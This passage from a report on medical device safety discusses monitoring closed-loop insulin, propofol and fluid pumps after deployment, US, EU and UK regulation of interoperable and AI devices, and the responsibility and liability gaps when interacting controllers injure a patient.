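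| Someone can give glucose within 15 minutes | Time from alert to a nurse taking over at the bedside | Any response over 15 minutes | The nurse in charge changes the staffing or returns insulin to manual control |
| Noradrenaline comes in saline | Pharmacy records | Any batch made with glucose | The pharmacist warns the unit before issuing it |
| Other controllers keep to their dose limits | Logs of fluid and propofol rates | Any dose above a limit | The duty doctor puts one controller under manual control |
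| The insulin pump's learned rule is still safe | Run 500 fixed test cases through it every week | Any unsafe dose after a feed stops | The manufacturer restores the previous version |

The first threshold involves a trade-off. The safety argument for a stopped feed allowed for a lost signal in 1 of 100 stops. If nurses stop feeds 200 times a week, the unit should expect about two lost signals a week, and sometimes more by chance.

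| Investigate after | False alarms while the rate is still 1 in 100 | Chance of noticing in any one week if the rate has risen to 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four lost signals in a week | One week in 7 | 85% |
| Six lost signals in a week | About one week in 60 | About 55% |

With the higher threshold, engineers would investigate a false alarm roughly every 14 months and have about an 80% chance of noticing the worse rate within two weeks. Noticing it from injuries alone would take far longer. In the same argument, all three safeguards fail together in 1 of 70,000 feed stops, and this unit would take just under seven years to reach that many stops.

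If the engineers can't bring the rate of lost signals back down, the hospital has to update the safety case with the new rate. At that rate, all three safeguards would fail together in about 1 in 23,000 stops, or roughly once every two and a quarter years. Someone with the authority to take the pumps out of automatic mode has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Burton and colleagues propose automating part of this work with a machine learning program that would use data from deployed systems to check whether the original safety case was accurate and show where it needs correcting. They call their proposals largely aspirational, although researchers have tried the idea on the treatment of an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. Such a program could find lost signals in the pumps' logs, but it could find the glucose in a noradrenaline syringe only if the pharmacy had recorded it.

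### Faults that staff correct

Monitoring becomes less reliable when staff are good at their jobs, because the number of injuries depends on them as well as on the pump:

injuries = dangerous decisions × share that staff fail to correct

Suppose a software update doubles the number of dangerous doses an insulin pump gives. Nurses notice that the pump has become erratic and watch it more closely. A few months later, the hospital gives each nurse a second patient.

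| Invented figures, per 10,000 pump-days | Dangerous decisions | Share that staff correct | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| After the update | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| After nurses take on a second patient | 20 | 50% | 10 |

A hospital that counts only injuries sees no change after the update, and might even take the steady injury count as evidence that each nurse can manage two patients. When injuries then rise fivefold, the hospital will probably blame staffing and leave the software unchanged.

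Counting clinicians' interventions would help. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests that devices log the number of interventions, every mode change and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure. But an intervention doesn't always mean that the pump was wrong. In the simulated ward described earlier, doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations as well as most of the unsafe ones. The hospital would need clinicians to review a sample of interventions, perhaps 20 a week, and judge which had prevented harm.

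Logs also don't record why staff work around a device. If nurses learn to pause the insulin by hand ten minutes before every scan because they don't trust the pump to detect that the feed has stopped, the log shows only routine pauses. Talking to the nurses every month might reveal the fault sooner than the data would.

A patient can also deteriorate while the reading stays steady, as when the insulin rate tripled overnight in the earlier example. The FDA warns that the usual alarm may never sound in such cases, so the hospital should monitor the noradrenaline dose as well as the blood pressure.

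### A phone app that drained insulin pumps

A 2024 recall shows that a medical device can stop delivering treatment because of a fault in software connected to it. Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 insulin pump works with a phone app. One version of the iPhone app had a fault that made it crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart caused more Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery and could make it shut down earlier than the user expected, stopping insulin delivery.

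The recall covered more than 85,000 users in the United States. By mid-April 2024 there were 224 reports of injury and none of death. The correction was a new version of the app.

The new app changed how often a phone contacted the pump, and therefore how long a charge lasted, but the pump and its dosing program stayed the same. At roughly one reported injury per 380 users, a trial of the app in 100 people would have had about a 77% chance of producing no injuries. Comparing battery drain between versions of the app would have needed far fewer people, because the drain affects many users for each one it injures. But somebody would first have had to consider battery life part of the safety case for an app update.

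### What the US regulator asks for

Among US rules, the FDA's closed-loop guidance comes closest to addressing the problem of four pumps at one bedside. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how patients respond to other treatments, including other closed-loop devices. It also asks them to characterise the interaction between control loops that may be used together, such as one that controls blood pressure with a drug and another that controls depth of anaesthesia. It recommends a process for detecting when another company changes a component that the device relies on. For devices in an integrated clinical environment, these changes can include changes to other devices in the network.

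A trial may have tested a dosing table with hourly adjustments, while a controller applies the same table much more often. The FDA recommends that manufacturers examine how the faster rate affects the patient. The insulin pump, for example, checks its dose 12 times as often as a nurse who checks hourly, so insulin from the last few adjustments may not yet have taken effect.

The FDA's guidance calls for evidence about interaction, but it is not binding, so a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance doesn't specify how many neighbouring products to test, and a manufacturer may not be able to obtain a competitor's dose limits. It also gives little specific advice on machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the model, how they trained it and which patients the data came from, and the FDA invites them to discuss their plans with it if they want more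 specific advice.

A separate guidance document from 2017 covers the electronic connection between interoperable devices, which exchange and use each other's data. A manufacturer following it should have evidence that the insulin pump reads the feed pump's messages correctly. That evidence does not show that two pumps with no electronic connection are safe when their drugs act on the same patient.

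The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the main document on updates. The manufacturer of an AI device can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, their effects, and how it will develop, test and introduce them. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, the plan might let the insulin pump's manufacturer retrain its model every six months on data from new patients, provided each version passes a fixed set of tests.

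This is better than leaving a faulty model in use because correcting it would take months of paperwork. But a change can stay within the plan and still invalidate a hospital's safety case, as the faster propofol controller did. Hospitals would be safer if the plan also committed the manufacturer to telling them, before installation, which of their assumptions an update affects.

The plan is harder to apply to a pump that adjusts its own rule at the bedside. If each pump in a 16-bed unit changes its rule once a day, the unit has 5,840 new versions a year. No person could test them all, so the plan would have to rely on automatic tests that run before each change takes effect, and the pump would keep its old rule if a test failed.

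The rules for AI devices are still incomplete. The FDA's guidance on managing these devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency has listed it for completion in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Regulators elsewhere are also adopting predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), for which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

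### Pumps, sensors and software cleared separately

In diabetes care, the FDA has gone further and made rules for combining products from different companies. Until 2019, it either cleared an insulin pump as a stand-alone device or approved it as part of a predefined system. Companies can now get separate clearance for a glucose sensor, a pump that accepts outside commands and the software that calculates the dose. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) created the category for these pumps.

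With three sensors, four pumps and five dosing programs on the market, there are 60 possible systems. The FDA would need 60 reviews to approve every system as a whole. Under assume-guarantee reasoning, it could instead review the 12 parts separately, as long as each part meets the specification that the others rely on.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the requirements for the dosing software, and these are binding. The manufacturer must:

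- specify how well a connected sensor or pump has to perform, and ensure that connected devices meet the specification
- show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns
- name the compatible insulins and devices on the label
- agree with the other manufacturers who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate them
- collect data after the product goes on sale, if the FDA considers it necessary, to look for rare harms

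The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose. The software has no display of its own, so its alerts reach the user through a compatible pump or a phone app. If the pump or app mishandles an alert, the software's own tests may not reveal the problem, so it makes sense to decide in advance who will investigate.

The fourth requirement is probably the most useful for hospitals to copy, because a faulty part can affect several companies' products. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about 3 million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings. Abbott had reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be linked to the fault. Some of these sensors can supply readings to other companies' dosing software, which would cut insulin in response to a falsely low reading.

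The scheme requires strong evidence about interaction, but only within one control loop for one kind of treatment. It does not specifically require testing beside a second controller that gives a different drug. It also serves a different setting from intravenous treatment of a patient with sepsis. The FDA cleared one of these pumps, made by DEKA, for giving insulin under the skin at home to people aged 13 and over.

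The software must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms, acknowledgements and lost connections, but it isn't required to record when a person overrides the dose. Records of overrides are the evidence most likely to expose a fault that staff keep correcting.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. If a manufacturer intends a device to be used with other equipment, the regulation legally requires the whole combination to be safe and not to impair the performance of any device in it. This requirement depends on the manufacturer's intent, and the makers of a fluid controller and a propofol controller may never mention each other's products, even though a hospital uses both at the same bedside.

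The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. A provider has to monitor its system after sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. No other rule described here requires monitoring of interactions so directly, but this one is limited to interactions between AI systems. It would cover two learned policies that treat the same patient, but might not cover an insulin pump run by a learned policy beside a noradrenaline pump that follows a simple formula. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

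England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case report, and organisations must reassess the risks when they change a system. A hospital must therefore assess the risks on its own wards, including those from other devices connected to the patient. But neither standard requires two infusion pumps to be tested together, so a hospital could meet its duty by listing "interaction with other infusions" as a hazard and "staff to monitor" as the control.

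Manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties since June 2025, including a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The 15 days start when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so the limit does little to speed up the reporting of an injury that everyone has attributed to the patient's sepsis.

### One injury and four parties

Suppose the hospital has replaced the patient's propofol and fluid pumps with closed-loop controllers from two companies. An update from the propofol company has made its controller faster. One night the propofol relaxes the patient's blood vessels before the fluid controller can respond, and the patient's blood pressure falls. The fluid controller reaches its maximum rate and sounds an alert. The nurse, who now has two patients, is helping the other one and arrives 20 minutes later. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage.

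Both controllers worked as designed. Burton and colleagues explain why it may be hard to find anyone who deserves blame. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing and its likely consequences. A responsibility gap arises when people helped to cause the harm but none of them met both conditions.

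| Party | What it controlled | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol company | The speed of its controller | Knowledge of which fluid controller stood beside it |
| Fluid company | Its own dose limit and alert | Knowledge of the propofol update |
| Hospital | The choice of pumps and the staffing | Knowledge of how the two controllers would affect each other |
| Nurse | When to answer the alert | The ability to be at two bedsides, and a warning that propofol was the cause |

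Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance does not remove responsibility. If the hospital had received notice of the update and never read it, or had doubled the nurses' workload without checking what the safety case assumed, it would deserve some of the blame. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on the assurance work, because once a manufacturer has written down an assumption and a hospital has agreed to monitor it, neither can later claim ignorance of it.

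To reduce the gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that designers use reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. A team of engineers, clinicians and others judges how the system should behave in difficult cases, such as whether a controller should keep a patient fully sedated while the blood pressure is falling. The team then compares those judgements with its wider principles and revises both until they are consistent. This could have produced a safer propofol controller. But as Burton and colleagues acknowledge, the method deals with choices made during design, and here both the update and the new rota came later.

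### Who pays

The liability gap is a separate problem. The patient may be unable to obtain money for care, which they need whether or not anyone deserves blame. Burton and colleagues explain how this could happen under English law as it stood in 2019.

If a nurse carelessly gives too much propofol, the nurse has committed a tort, a civil wrong that entitles the injured person to compensation. Under vicarious liability, employers are responsible for their staff's torts, so the hospital must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. A pump is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so the hospital is not vicariously liable when a pump gives the same dose.

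The patient could instead claim that the hospital was negligent in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the pumps, but would have to prove it. A hospital that followed the manufacturers' instructions will rarely be at fault. A patient who sued the manufacturers for negligence would also have to prove it, and compliance with official standards counts in a manufacturer's favour.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims against a manufacturer without proof of fault, but the patient must prove that the product was defective. Burton and colleagues identify several obstacles to such claims. The Act may not cover software delivered over the internet. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect appeared after it supplied the product, which is a serious problem with a pump that keeps learning. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the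 time. In this case, the patient might not even be able to prove a defect, since each controller, taken alone, may have none.

A hospital can save money by replacing manual work with a more dangerous machine if patients can recover less compensation for the harm the machine causes. Suppose errors in manual dosing cause £100,000 of harm a year, and the hospital pays for all of it. Autonomous pumps would cause £150,000 of harm a year, but patients could recover only £30,000 from the hospital. By switching to the pumps, the hospital would save £70,000 a year in compensation, while patients would bear £120,000 of losses. Burton and colleagues argue that the law should be "tech neutral", so that it favours a machine over a person only when the machine is safer.

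They propose a new law that would treat an autonomous system as if it were a person, solely to make its user liable. The hospital would then be liable for a pump as it is for a nurse. They reject full legal personhood, which would also let machines own property and sue people. The advantages of the proposal are that the patient would have one obvious organisation to claim from and that this organisation chose the pumps and set the staffing.

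The new law would work less well when two pumps cause an injury together. A court would judge each controller as if it were a person and ask whether it had acted carelessly. The fluid controller gave fluid because blood pressure was low, and the propofol controller gave more propofol because sedation was light. Careful people with the same information might have done the same. Neither controller would then have committed a tort, and the patient could receive no compensation. To cover such injuries, the law would need to treat all the hospital's pumps as a single imaginary clinician, who would have been careless to keep giving propofol while the pressure fell.

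Another option is to make an insurer pay, as the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does for people injured by self-driving vehicles. This avoids a long dispute over which component failed, but it relies on the compulsory insurance that drivers already have. Burton and colleagues regard the Act as an ad hoc solution that leaves other autonomous systems uncovered. They also suggest that compensation could be part of an industry code of practice, which would be quicker to introduce than a law but easier for a company to ignore.

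The EU has strengthened claims against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. That would help this patient considerably, because the propofol company could have foreseen that hospitals would use its controller beside a fluid controller. Burton and colleagues object to relying on manufacturers alone because hospitals would still avoid paying for harm caused by their own choices, such as giving each nurse two patients.

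### Why the nurse is the easiest person to blame

The liability gap also gives the patient's lawyers a reason to focus on the nurse, who has the least control over the system. A claim about the pumps requires proof of a defect or of negligence by a company or the hospital. It is simpler to show that the nurse was careless in missing the alert, in which case the hospital has to pay under the ordinary rules.

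The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over it, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Before anyone had used the insulin pump, the intensive care nurse and the developer whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed expected someone to be blamed in much this way.

A device log can show that a clinician responded late without showing why. For example, a log like the one the FDA requires for insulin dosing software would record that an alert sounded at 02:14 and that nobody acknowledged it until 02:34. It would also list the nine alerts the same pump had sounded since midnight, but it need not record that they were unnecessary, that the nurse had two patients or that one of them was vomiting. To find out why the response was late, an investigator also needs the rota,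 both patients' notes and the nurse's own account.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a person in the driving seat explicit immunity from prosecution for many driving offences while the car is driving itself. A similar rule for nurses could cover doses that a pump set without a nurse's approval, while leaving nurses responsible for ignoring alerts they could have answered. The boundary would be hard to draw when an alert was clear but the nurse had a good reason not to come.

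Blaming the nurse would also weaken monitoring. A hospital learns about hidden faults mainly from staff who report that they overrode a pump or nearly missed an alert. If those reports can serve as evidence against the nurses who file them, many will correct the dose without reporting the problem.
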